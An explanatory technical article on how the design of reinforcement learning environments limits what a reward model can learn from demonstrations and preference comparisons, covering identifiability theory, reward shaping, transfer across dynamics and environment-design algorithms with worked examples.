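# How reinforcement learning environments shape what a reward model can learn

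## How a reward is learned from behaviour in an environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but for many practical tasks nobody has a suitable formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how. Yet nearly everyone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Engineers can therefore fit a function, called a reward model, to human or automated judgements of behaviour and use its output as the reward.

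The environment is where the behaviour that people show or judge takes place, such as a kitchen, a physics simulator or a code repository. It limits which behaviour can occur, and therefore which preferences the data can contain. Someone who only watches a robot cook in an empty kitchen can't object to how it moves around a toddler, so a reward model trained on that person's judgements will have no evidence about how the robot should move when a toddler is there.

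### Environments as decision processes

The standard formal description of an environment with a reward is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as a tuple (S, A, P, R, d₀, γ):

- S is the set of states that the world can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- P is the dynamics. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s. It depends on nothing earlier than s and a, which is the "Markov" property.
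- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- d₀ is the probability distribution of start states.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps into the future counts for γᵗ of its face value.

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the environment provides the states, actions and dynamics, but the task designer has to supply the reward.

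A policy π is the rule by which the agent picks actions, and it may involve chance. One run produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

Start states and dynamics may also be random, so a policy is judged by its average return, J(π). Regret is the best policy's average return minus J(π), both measured under the true reward.

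*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) uses a small maze as an example. The states are squares, the actions are steps, and obstacles determine where a step can lead. Three goal squares carry a reward of 1 each, lava squares carry −1, and γ is 0.9. If the nearest goal is four steps from the start, the next is nine, and the run ends on arrival, then the near goal is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 and the farther one 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. The best policy walks to the near goal, and a policy that walks to the farther one has a regret of about 0.27. If a wall across the corridor makes the near goal twelve steps away, its value drops to 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28, and the best policy walks to the other goal instead, even though the reward is unchanged.

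The formalism also applies to language models that act through software. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a run starts with a task prompt, the state is the interaction so far, and an action is a string of tokens that forms a reply, a code edit or a tool call.

### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works from demonstrations, which are trajectories by an expert who supposedly pursues the true reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stated the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Real experts slip, so later methods typically assume someone who picks better actions more often without always picking the best:

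P(a | s) = exp(c Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(c Q(s, b)), with the sum running over all actions b

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and c measures how reliable the expert is. If the Q-values of two actions differ by 0.3, an expert with c = 10 takes the better one about 95% of the time, and an expert with c = 1 only about 57%. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) explains that, under this assumption, the expert acts almost at random when little is at stake and nearly always chooses well when a lot is. The learner can therefore infer little from choices between actions with nearly equal Q-values.

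The learning algorithm uses the formula to infer the reward from the expert's actions. For each candidate reward, it computes how probable each recorded action would have been, multiplies those probabilities together, and favours the candidates that make the actions likely. If an expert walks around a strip of lava when a straight line would have been quicker, a reward that treats lava as harmless is a poor candidate. Maximum-entropy IRL, a closely related method, applies the same idea to whole trajectories, with the probability of a trajectory growing exponentially with its return.

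Q depends on the environment's dynamics. A detour is evidence that the expert was avoiding something only if the direct route was open; if a wall blocked that route, the same steps would be little evidence of any preference. So the algorithm needs a model or simulator of the environment to interpret a demonstration, and the same steps can support different rewards in different environments. Ng and Russell had also identified a problem that better modelling of the expert does not remove, which they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal.

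### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task, and few people can control a robot that has many joints and a body unlike their own. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine. A preference comparison only requires a person to look at two trajectories, or two short clips from them, and indicate which is better.

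The usual link between such answers and a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where R(A) and R(B) are the sums of the rewards in each clip. Say the reward model assigns 3 to A and 2 to B. The predicted probability that the person picks A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. If A scores 5, the probability is 0.95. Scores of 103 and 102 give 0.73 again, because only the difference enters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where a gap in points predicts how often one player beats the other. To fit the reward model, a training algorithm adjusts its parameters until the answers that people actually gave come out as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since human judges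 make some mistakes however glaring the difference.

The Bradley-Terry formula does not include the environment's dynamics. In this kind of learning, the environment affects which clips people can compare, because they can only rank what some policy has managed to do there. The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by summing its rewards, which they may not do. Yu and colleagues describe an alternative model in which people judge by how far each action falls short of the best one available. If that is closer to the truth, the dynamics also affect people's judgements, because they help determine which action was best.

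### What an environment designer can change

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, formalised the designer's freedom as a set of free parameters, which turn an unfinished environment into a specific one. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the positions of walls in a maze and the friction in a physics simulation as examples. A fuller list of what a designer can set would be:

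- the dynamics, such as friction, gravity or the build of a robot's body
- the layout, meaning walls, obstacles or roads
- the start states
- the objects in the scene, and which of their features the agent and the human judge get to see
- the tasks or, for a language model, the prompts
- the tools and other actions on offer
- the length of an episode (one run from start to finish) and the conditions that end it
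- the checker, a program that scores the outcome of a task, such as a set of unit tests for code

Some of these take almost no effort to vary. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention moving an object, adding an obstacle or, for driving, recording at another time of day.

*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) reports large effects from the choice of start states. Standard simulated walkers begin every episode in nearly the same pose. A policy for the two-legged Walker2D trained only from that pose earned 199 points when its starting joint angles could vary over half of their range, while a policy trained on the wider range earned 1,793. The simulated cheetah showed no such gap, probably because it is stable on the ground and soon settles into similar states from any start. With wider starts, learning was slower and final scores were mostly lower. These experiments used hand-written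 rewards, but a reward model that had only the narrow runs to learn from would have had the same narrow range of poses in its data.

Many simulators stop the run when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues found that an agent can learn something about the task from such rules even if it never observes a reward, so they removed the early endings to make the judges' comparisons its only guidance. They also dropped the benchmark's penalty on large torques, because the judges could not see torques in the clips and so could not express a preference about them.

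What counts as the environment is partly a matter of definition. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as everything outside the agent, including users and the design of the feedback. A narrower definition limits the environment to the world the agent acts in, and a separate reward model or checker scores what happens there. The narrower definition makes it easier to tell whether a fault lies in the environment or in the scoring.

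### The training loop

Training on preference comparisons goes round in a circle:

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. At the outset its parameters are random, so the first clips show mostly flailing.
2. People compare pairs of clips. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues these lasted one to two seconds, and an answer took three to five.
3. A supervised learning algorithm fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
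4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that it earns more of the learned reward.
5. The changed policy produces new trajectories, some of them unlike anything that people have judged, and these supply the next comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected human comparisons and fitted the reward model in parallel. With 700 comparisons per task, they nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900, they taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function. They chose pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed, though in some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can instead run in sequence, where an expert acts, an algorithm fits a reward to that behaviour, and a policy then trains on the reward.

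Either way, the environment provides the evidence about the reward and is also where a policy trains on that reward. The robotics experiments used one simulator for both, but the two environments can differ. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a source environment, where the expert acts, from a target environment that may have different dynamics. Errors in the target can then come from a faulty reward learned in the source or from faulty learning in the target. People want a learned reward in large part because they hope to transfer it in this way. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces IRL to the hope that a reward will summarize a task more briefly than a policy does and carry over better to new settings.

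Training a policy on a reward model demands more of the model than fitting it to data does. Fitting only requires the model to rank the trajectories in the data correctly, while training searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that no judge ever saw. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can produce poor policies. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore test a learned reward by training a new policy on it, including in environments where the expert never acted, and scoring that policy under the true reward.

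### How the evidence can fall short

In a maze with three goals, an expert who always starts from the same place, with the same walls, walks to the nearest goal every time. The demonstrations never reach the other two goals, so a reward with one goal explains them about as well as a reward with three. More demonstrations in the same maze would not help, because they would all end at the same goal. Changing the maze does help, and Kleine Buening and colleagues located all three goals by choosing new layouts for the expert.

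In other cases the environment could have supplied the evidence, but too little data came from the situations that mattered. Christiano and colleagues tried gathering all their comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. An automated judge with access to the real score made the comparisons, so human error cannot explain the result. The value of scoring is also observable in Pong. They attribute the failure to the fact that the states a policy visits change as it learns, so the early comparisons captured only part of the reward. The remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy improves, without changing the game.

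Even plentiful data can fit two different rewards. In the fixed maze, the nearest goal is in the top right corner. If the reward model sees a picture of the maze in which goals are green, every demonstration ends on a green square in that corner, so "reach green" fits the data exactly as well as "reach the corner". If the goal moves, the two rewards favour different paths. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a similar hazard in hand-shaped rewards, which can reinforce behaviour that usually accompanies the true objective but has no value of its own.

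Strictly, the evidence could not settle the question of the corner either, and the corner is not sharply distinct from the unvisited goals. In practice, a designer can more easily notice the problem with the unvisited goals, because a map of where the expert walked has blank areas around both of them. The same map shows no sign of a problem at the green square in the corner, which the expert reached every time.

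## What one environment can and cannot reveal about a reward

In the fixed maze, the demonstrations left two goals unvisited and could not distinguish green squares from the top right corner. Even if an expert acted in one environment forever, reaching every state and trying every action, so that a learner knew the expert's policy and the dynamics exactly, the reward would not be identifiable. Rewards that differ in ways that matter would still fit the data, a degeneracy that Ng and Russell described, and some of them lead to bad behaviour once the dynamics change.

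### One free number per state

Most of the theory concerns an expert with entropy-regularised choices. Such an expert maximises the discounted sum of

r(s, a) + (1/η) H(π(· | s))

where H is the entropy of the policy in state s, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The number η measures how reliable the expert is, as c did for the noisy expert described earlier, but this expert also values being able to vary its choices later on.

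Let V(s) be the most that the expert can expect from state s onwards, entropy included. Taking action a in state s is then worth Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where E averages over the possible next states s′. The best policy for this objective is

π(a | s) = exp(η (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Taking logarithms, dividing by η and writing out Q gives

(1/η) log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

and therefore

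r(s, a) = (1/η) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

A learner who has watched for long enough knows π and the dynamics, but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V can be any function of the state. For any choice of V, the formula gives a reward r for which the observed policy is optimal. Counting unknowns gives the same result. In a maze with 100 squares and 4 moves, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each square must add up to 1, so 100 remain undetermined, one per state.

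If V is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to r(s, a) = (1/η) log π(a | s). This reward is higher for actions the expert chose more often in a given state. It contains no goal, yet it explains the demonstrations perfectly. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods implicitly treat V as constant, which amounts to assuming the expert does not look ahead.

An expert who never makes a mistake provides even less information. The expert's behaviour shows which action is best in each state but not by how much, and a reward of zero everywhere would also make that behaviour optimal.

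A further gap is that the rewards of states the expert cannot reach can be anything, since nobody observes any choices there. A perfect expert also leaves many reachable states unvisited. In the maze with one goal four steps away and another nine steps away, the expert would walk to the nearer goal if the farther goal's reward were anything below 0.9⁻⁵ ≈ 1.69, including a large negative number. An entropy-regularised expert would occasionally walk to the farther goal, so unlimited data from it would eventually cover every reachable state.

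### A reward that works only where it was learned

A very small environment is enough to show the danger. From the start, action L leads to state A and action R leads to state B. In both A and B there is only one thing to do, which ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The true reward is 1 at B and 0 elsewhere, and a second reward fits the same behaviour:

| | For L | For R | At A | At B | Return of L | Return of R |
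|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Shaped reward | 9 | 0 | −10 | 1 | 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

An expert with η = 1 would choose R about 71% of the time under either reward, so no number of demonstrations could distinguish the two rewards.

In an environment where L ends the episode immediately, L is still worth 0 and R is still worth 0.9 under the true reward. Under the shaped reward, L is worth 9, because the agent never passes through A and never incurs the −10. A policy trained on the shaped reward therefore takes L and has a regret of 0.9, which is all it could have gained.

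The shaped reward comes from potential shaping, which adds terms that cancel along every path. Choose a number Φ(s) for each state, with Φ = 0 once the episode is over, and add

γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of every step from s to s′. Here Φ(A) = 10 and Φ is 0 elsewhere, so L gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the step out of A loses 10. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, and the return changes only by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. In terms of the earlier formula, the shaping has moved V(A) from 0 to −10.

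Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this fails under new dynamics. Shaping is harmless in any environment as long as the added terms are computed from the transitions that occur there. In the changed environment, L leads straight to the end, where Φ is 0, so the correct added term for L would be 0. But a reward model that takes only the state and the action as input has stored 9 for L, a value that depends on where L used to lead.

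### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. They let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. Demonstrations from a noisy expert then leave three things open:

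- potential shaping, with any Φ
- any reshuffling of reward among the possible next states of an action that keeps the average the same, which they call S′-redistribution
- the reward of every transition that the agent cannot reach

The result is the same for the entropy-regularised expert and the noisy expert of the previous section, but the list is longer for a perfect expert. None of this matters to someone who only wants a good policy in the same environment, because every remaining reward has the same best policy there.

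In theory, preference comparisons leave less of the reward ambiguous. If people compare clips of any length according to the Bradley-Terry model, only the rewards of impossible transitions remain undetermined. The comparisons can detect shaping because a clip can stop before the added terms cancel. For example, two clips that stop on arrival at A and at B are both worth 0 under the true reward, so a judge should pick each half the time. Under the shaped reward, the clip with L is worth 9 and the other 0, so a judge should almost always pick the clip with L. A few such comparisons would rule out the shaped reward.

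Short clips have this advantage only if judges ignore what comes after the clip. They lose it if judges rate each action by its shortfall from the best one, as in the model from Yu and colleagues. Potential shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the shortfall of L is 0.9 under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues also assume that judges compare clips of different lengths. If all clips were the same length, adding a constant to every reward would not change any answers.

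When judges compare whole runs, the start states determine which shaping the comparisons can rule out. Skalse and colleagues show that they cannot rule out shaping with any Φ that takes the same value at all start states. If every run begins in one state, every Φ meets this condition, so no shaping is ruled out. In the L and R example, a designer could start some runs in A. Under the true reward, such a run is worth 0, and a run from the usual start that takes R is worth 0.9. The shaped reward makes the run from A worth −10, so the sizes of the judges' preferences would reveal the shaping.

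Comparisons reveal the sizes of reward differences only because judges make mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the exact difference in reward between two clips could be calculated from how often judges make mistakes. Error-free judges would provide only a ranking. In an environment with chance, a ranking may not be enough to find the best policy, because knowing that X is better than Y and Y is better than Z does not settle whether getting Y for certain is better than a coin flip between X and Z. The theorem relies heavily on judges making mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes, which real judges are unlikely to do.

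### When the dynamics change

S′-redistribution matters when the dynamics change. Suppose an action leads to X or Y, each with probability 0.5, and the true reward is 0 either way. A false reward of +50 for landing in X and −50 for landing in Y has the same average, so the expert would behave identically under both. If the probability of X is 0.6 in the new environment, the action's average reward under the false version rises to 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10, while the true average is still 0. With the signs swapped, the false average would fall to −10.

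Skalse and colleagues generalize this result. For any true reward, any two sets of dynamics, and any target value for each state and action, there is a reward that fits the demonstrations in the first environment perfectly and whose average in the second equals the target for every action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two. So the demonstrations place no limit on how the learned reward scores those actions in the second environment. Skalse and colleagues note that this applies when moving from a simulator to a real robot, where the dynamics usually differ slightly.

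The lemma establishes that such a reward exists, but not that a learning algorithm would arrive at it. That depends on the algorithm, and one that favours small or simple rewards probably would not choose +50 and −50 when 0 and 0 fit equally well. Comparisons also offer some protection, since a judge who sees one clip end in X and another end in Y can report no preference between them. But comparisons offer no protection for transitions that were impossible in training, such as L leading straight to the end.

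### What a second environment adds

We can learn considerably more about a reward if the same reward drives an expert in two environments. In the L and R example, suppose the expert also acts in the version where L ends the episode at once. The original version shows that L followed by A is worth 0.9 less than R followed by B. The new version shows that L alone is also worth 0.9 less than R followed by B. The reward at A must therefore be 0, which rules out the shaped reward with its −10.

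We still can't tell from the data whether the expert values choosing R or reaching B. We could find out with a third version of the environment in which R ends the episode immediately. Each new version separates two rewards that always occurred together in the earlier ones.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Both environments must have the same states and actions, and the expert the same reward r(s, a), but the dynamics may differ. Writing the reward formula once for each environment and setting the two equal gives

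(1/η) [log π₁(a | s) − log π₂(a | s)] = V₂(s) − γ E₂[V₂(s′)] − V₁(s) + γ E₁[V₁(s′)]

The demonstrations give the left side, and the right side contains the unknown value functions V₁ and V₂, which makes 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. Each state-action pair gives one equation, so if the two environments' dynamics differ enough, the equations determine the values, and therefore the reward, each up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the requirement in terms of shaping by saying that no change to the reward, other than a constant, may count as shaping in both environments.

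Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the requirement into something a computer can check. For each action a, let T₁ and T₂ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments and I the identity matrix. Place I − γT₁ next to I − γT₂, and stack the resulting blocks for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the whole matrix has rank

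2|S| − 1

The rank is the number of independent columns. There are 2|S| columns, and one is always redundant because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour.

Environments don't need to be unusual to pass this test. Rolland and colleagues generated random dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 for all 100 random seeds. Two versions of a 100-square grid also passed, though they differed only in whether the agent slipped to a neighbouring square 40% or 20% of the time. In that grid, using two experts with different discount factors was also enough, with no change to the dynamics.

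A known deadline can sometimes make the second environment unnecessary. With one action left, an expert cares only about the immediate reward, and with two left it also cares about the next one. Cao and colleagues show that a deadline can make a reward identifiable up to a constant in a single environment, provided that the actions lead to varied enough paths and the learner knows any reward given at the end. If the L and R episode stopped after one action, an expert with the true reward would be indifferent between them, while one with the shaped reward would choose L.

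Some rewards cannot be identified from an expert's behaviour, however many environments the expert acts in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, a part of the state that evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. If that variable is the weather, for example, a bonus for sunshine raises the return of every policy equally, so no expert's behaviour can show whether the bonus exists.

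Such a gap need not hurt transfer. A learned reward with a spurious sunshine bonus still produces the right policy wherever the agent has no influence over the weather. Rolland and colleagues show that a learned reward is guaranteed to give an optimal policy in a new environment exactly when demonstrations from that environment would add nothing to what the earlier ones established. In a windy grid with 400 states, the reward was never identifiable, but a reward learned from four experts with different wind patterns gave an optimal policy under wind patterns that none of them had faced. The guarantee covers only dynamics that meet the condition, so an agent that could choose how long to stay in the sun might well act on the bonus.

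### How different the environments must be

A rank condition either holds or fails, and a minute difference between two environments is enough for it to hold. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this can be misleading when the learner has only a finite set of demonstrations.

Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does, so the demonstrations contain no information about which state the expert prefers. In the second environment, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero. But when β is tiny, the expert's preference barely affects its behaviour, and the reverse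 of the true reward fits both experts almost perfectly.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then consider a third environment, in which an agent in state 1 can choose to stay there. With γ = 0.9 and an even chance of starting in either state, the best policy earns a return of 9.5, and a policy that maximises the reversed reward earns 5.0. With the entropy term included, they calculate a loss of about 4.81.

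They therefore replace exact recovery with a goal that tolerates error. A learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if its optimal policy loses at most ε under the true reward for all dynamics in the set. They measure how much two environments differ with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional spaces. A reward can be treated as a point with one coordinate for each state-action pair. The changes V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] that cannot be detected from an expert's behaviour form a flat space through that point, and its tilt depends on the dynamics.

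Two environments give two such spaces, and the true reward lies where they meet. Both always contain the constant shifts, so the first principal angle is zero. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. If θ₂ is small, the spaces are nearly parallel, and a slight error in the position of either one moves the apparent meeting point a long way. If both experts come within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, that reward is ε-transferable to all dynamics with

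ε = ε̂ / (C sin²(θ₂/2))

where C depends on the possible rewards and on how random the experts' choices are. Reducing θ₂ from 60° to 6° makes this bound about 91 times looser.

The guarantee is weak in absolute terms because, for the entropy used here, the bound contains a factor exp(2R / (τ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward and τ is 1/η. With R = 1, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, that factor is about 485 million. The bound is for the worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether a tighter one exists.

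The experiment is better evidence for the role of the angle than for the numbers. It used demonstrations from two experts in a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and tested the learned reward with a south wind and in a windless grid with the actions swapped. Stronger winds increased θ₂, and the learned reward transferred better to both test environments.

A reward learned from a single expert also provably transfers, approximately, to dynamics close enough to the original, where "close" means that the largest principal angle is small. A second environment used to pin down the reward from demonstrations should therefore be very different from the first, but a new environment in which a learned reward is reused should be similar to the one where it was learned.

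### What the reward may depend on

According to Skalse and colleagues, a small change in dynamics can ruin a learned reward, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that small changes are safe. The results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what the reward may depend on. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare earlier work on this point. Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, and Cao and colleagues let it depend on the state and action.

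| The reward may depend on | What demonstrations in one environment leave open | What happens under new dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| State, action and next state | Shaping, redistribution among next states, unreachable transitions | No guarantee for any action whose outcome probabilities changed |
| State and action | One number per state, and unreachable states | Approximately safe nearby; safe everywhere after two sufficiently different environments, up to error |
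| State only | A constant, if the actions differ enough in where they lead | Safe if only the constant is open |

In one fixed environment, letting the reward depend on the next state adds nothing, because the expert responds only to the average reward over next states. When the dynamics change, that average changes too. The two-environment theorem assumes that r(s, a) is the same in both environments, which fails when the reward depends on the outcome. In the coin-flip example, a model that takes only the state and action as input would assign the action a reward of 0 in both environments and could not represent +50 and −50. The local guarantee of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also assumes a limit on the size of rewards.

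People often care about outcomes, such as whether a cup broke. A designer can include the broken cup in the description of the state, so that the reward depends only on the state. The model can then represent rewards for outcomes that occurred, but if no cup broke in training, the broken cup is a state that training never reached.

The positive results also assume a correct model of the expert, including how random its choices are and how it discounts the future. Skalse and Abate note that most IRL assumes exponential discounting, while much behavioural research describes human discounting as hyperbolic, meaning that the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over longer ones. A learner that used the wrong model to solve the equations above would still obtain a definite reward, but that reward might be incorrect.

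### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues use the restriction to states in a practical algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). It trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from those of a policy, while the policy trains to become indistinguishable from the expert. The classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

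The function g is the learned reward, and h accounts for the shaping. In a deterministic environment where the true reward depends only on the state, g equals the true reward and h equals the value function V at the optimum, each up to a constant. After training, the user keeps g and discards h.

The argument requires the environment's dynamics to meet Fu and colleagues' decomposability condition. Suppose two state-only rewards lead to the same policy. Their difference must then have the form γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This difference cannot depend on the action, so in a deterministic environment all the states that an agent can reach from s in one step must have the same Φ. Two states are linked if some state leads to both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. Φ is then the same everywhere, and the two rewards differ by a constant.

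The L and R environment fails this condition. A and B are linked because the start can lead to either, but no state can lead either to one of them or to the end of the episode. A state-only reward of −5 at A and −4 at B therefore fits the demonstrations, because R's return is still 0.9 higher than L's. If L is then changed to end the episode at once, L is worth 0 and R is worth −3.6, so the policy again chooses L. Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if it is added at every step and all runs have the same length, and here choosing L shortens the run. If the training environment had also offered an action that ended the episode immediately, the expert's use of it would have determined the rewards at A and B relative to stopping.

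In environments with random transitions, decomposability does not guarantee a transferable reward. The first environment in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example is decomposable because either state can follow any state, yet the actions have no effect there and the reversed reward fits perfectly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also identifies such cases and proposes a condition on the rank of the transition matrix instead. Rolland and colleagues use a condition from Cao and colleagues, which requires that subtracting each action's transition matrix from that of a reference action and stacking the differences give a matrix of rank |S| − 1. The example fails this condition because its actions have no effect, so the differences are all zero.

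Where the conditions hold, restricting the reward to depend only on the state can make a large difference. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward, which led to an optimal policy under new dynamics. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, and the resulting policy was only slightly better than random. In a maze where a wall moved between training and testing, the action-dependent rewards favored the old path, which was now blocked, while the agent using the state-only reward went round the other side to the goal.

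Another experiment used a simulated four-legged robot, with two of its legs shrunk and disabled after the initial training. A policy trained on the state-only reward learned to turn and crawl forwards, and scored 130.3. A policy copied from the intact robot scored −58.8. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, more than twice the score from the state-only reward.

The restriction also has a drawback when no transfer is involved, because a state-only reward cannot represent a preference about the actions themselves, such as using less force. When Fu and colleagues tested plain imitation on a simulated cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an action-dependent reward and 891.9 with a state-only one.

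## Choosing environments for demonstrations

Two environments can be enough to identify a reward, but only if their dynamics differ in the right way. A robotics lab can easily change an object's friction or mass, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time, so the learner should choose carefully which environment the expert demonstrates in next. Several algorithms now make that choice.

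*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an ideal case in which the learner can set the expert any task. It splits the reward into a part that the learner knows and controls, such as a bonus for parking the car, and a part that the expert brings to every task, such as not boxing in the neighbours. To find the second part, the learner can use a task in which the expert either stays in a state s or moves permanently to a reference state with a reward of zero. The learner attaches a known penalty to s. If the expert stays despite a penalty of 0.5, the expert's own reward for s is at least 0.5, and the next penalty can be 0.75. If the expert leaves, the next penalty can be 0.25.

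This is a binary search, and it runs in every state at once because the learner sees what the expert does from each state. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find each reward to within 0.01, however many states there are.

Few learners can choose their tasks that freely. Amin and colleagues also consider tasks the learner doesn't choose. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short of optimal by more than ε, which counts as a mistake. With d unknown reward parameters, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, and in the worst case every algorithm makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε). The learner can stop making mistakes without identifying the reward. For example, if the same task came up every day, it could copy the first demonstration and never need another.

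### Picking the environment with the most regret

Kleine Buening and colleagues work between these two cases. Their learner can choose from a set of environments but can't alter the reward. Their algorithm for small worlds, ED-BIRL (environment design for Bayesian IRL), repeats four steps:

1. Sample many rewards from the current belief, which is a probability distribution over possible rewards.
2. For each candidate environment, find the policy with the lowest average regret over the sampled rewards.
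3. Choose the environment where this lowest average regret is highest.
4. Observe the expert there and update the belief.

In symbols, the chosen environment T solves

max over T of min over π of E[ J\*(R, T) − J(π, R, T) ]

where J\* is the return of the best policy for reward R in environment T, and E averages over the belief about R. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this objective maximin Bayesian regret. The update multiplies the prior probability of each reward by the probability of every demonstration so far, computed under the dynamics of the environment where the expert gave it.

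In the maze with the near goal, for example, the expert has walked to that goal, N, four steps from the start. The learner now believes there is one more goal, equally likely to be at square F or square G. Both squares are nine steps from the start, in opposite directions, and a run lasts only twelve steps, so the agent can't try both.

| Candidate maze | Best policy under the belief | Average regret |
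|---|---|---|
| N four steps away, as before | Walk to N | 0 |
| N twelve steps away | Walk to N | 0.9⁹ − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.10 |
| N walled off | Walk to F, or to G | 0.5 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.19 |
| N, F and G all walled off | Anything | 0 |

The algorithm chooses the third maze, where the expert's walk reveals the second goal. In the second maze, the agent can safely walk to N, which limits how much reward it can lose through ignorance. The minimum over policies accounts for this safe option.

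Expected return is linear in the reward, so finding the safest policy, the one with the lowest average regret, only requires optimizing for the average reward under the belief. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that once the highest average regret in the set of environments falls to zero, optimizing this average reward produces an optimal policy in every one of them.

Some uncertainty about the reward never affects which environment the algorithm chooses. If the learner is unsure of the reward for a square that no good policy would visit in any available environment, that uncertainty causes no regret, so the algorithm doesn't use a demonstration to reduce it. Kleine Buening and colleagues see this as an advantage over methods that try to reduce all uncertainty about the reward.

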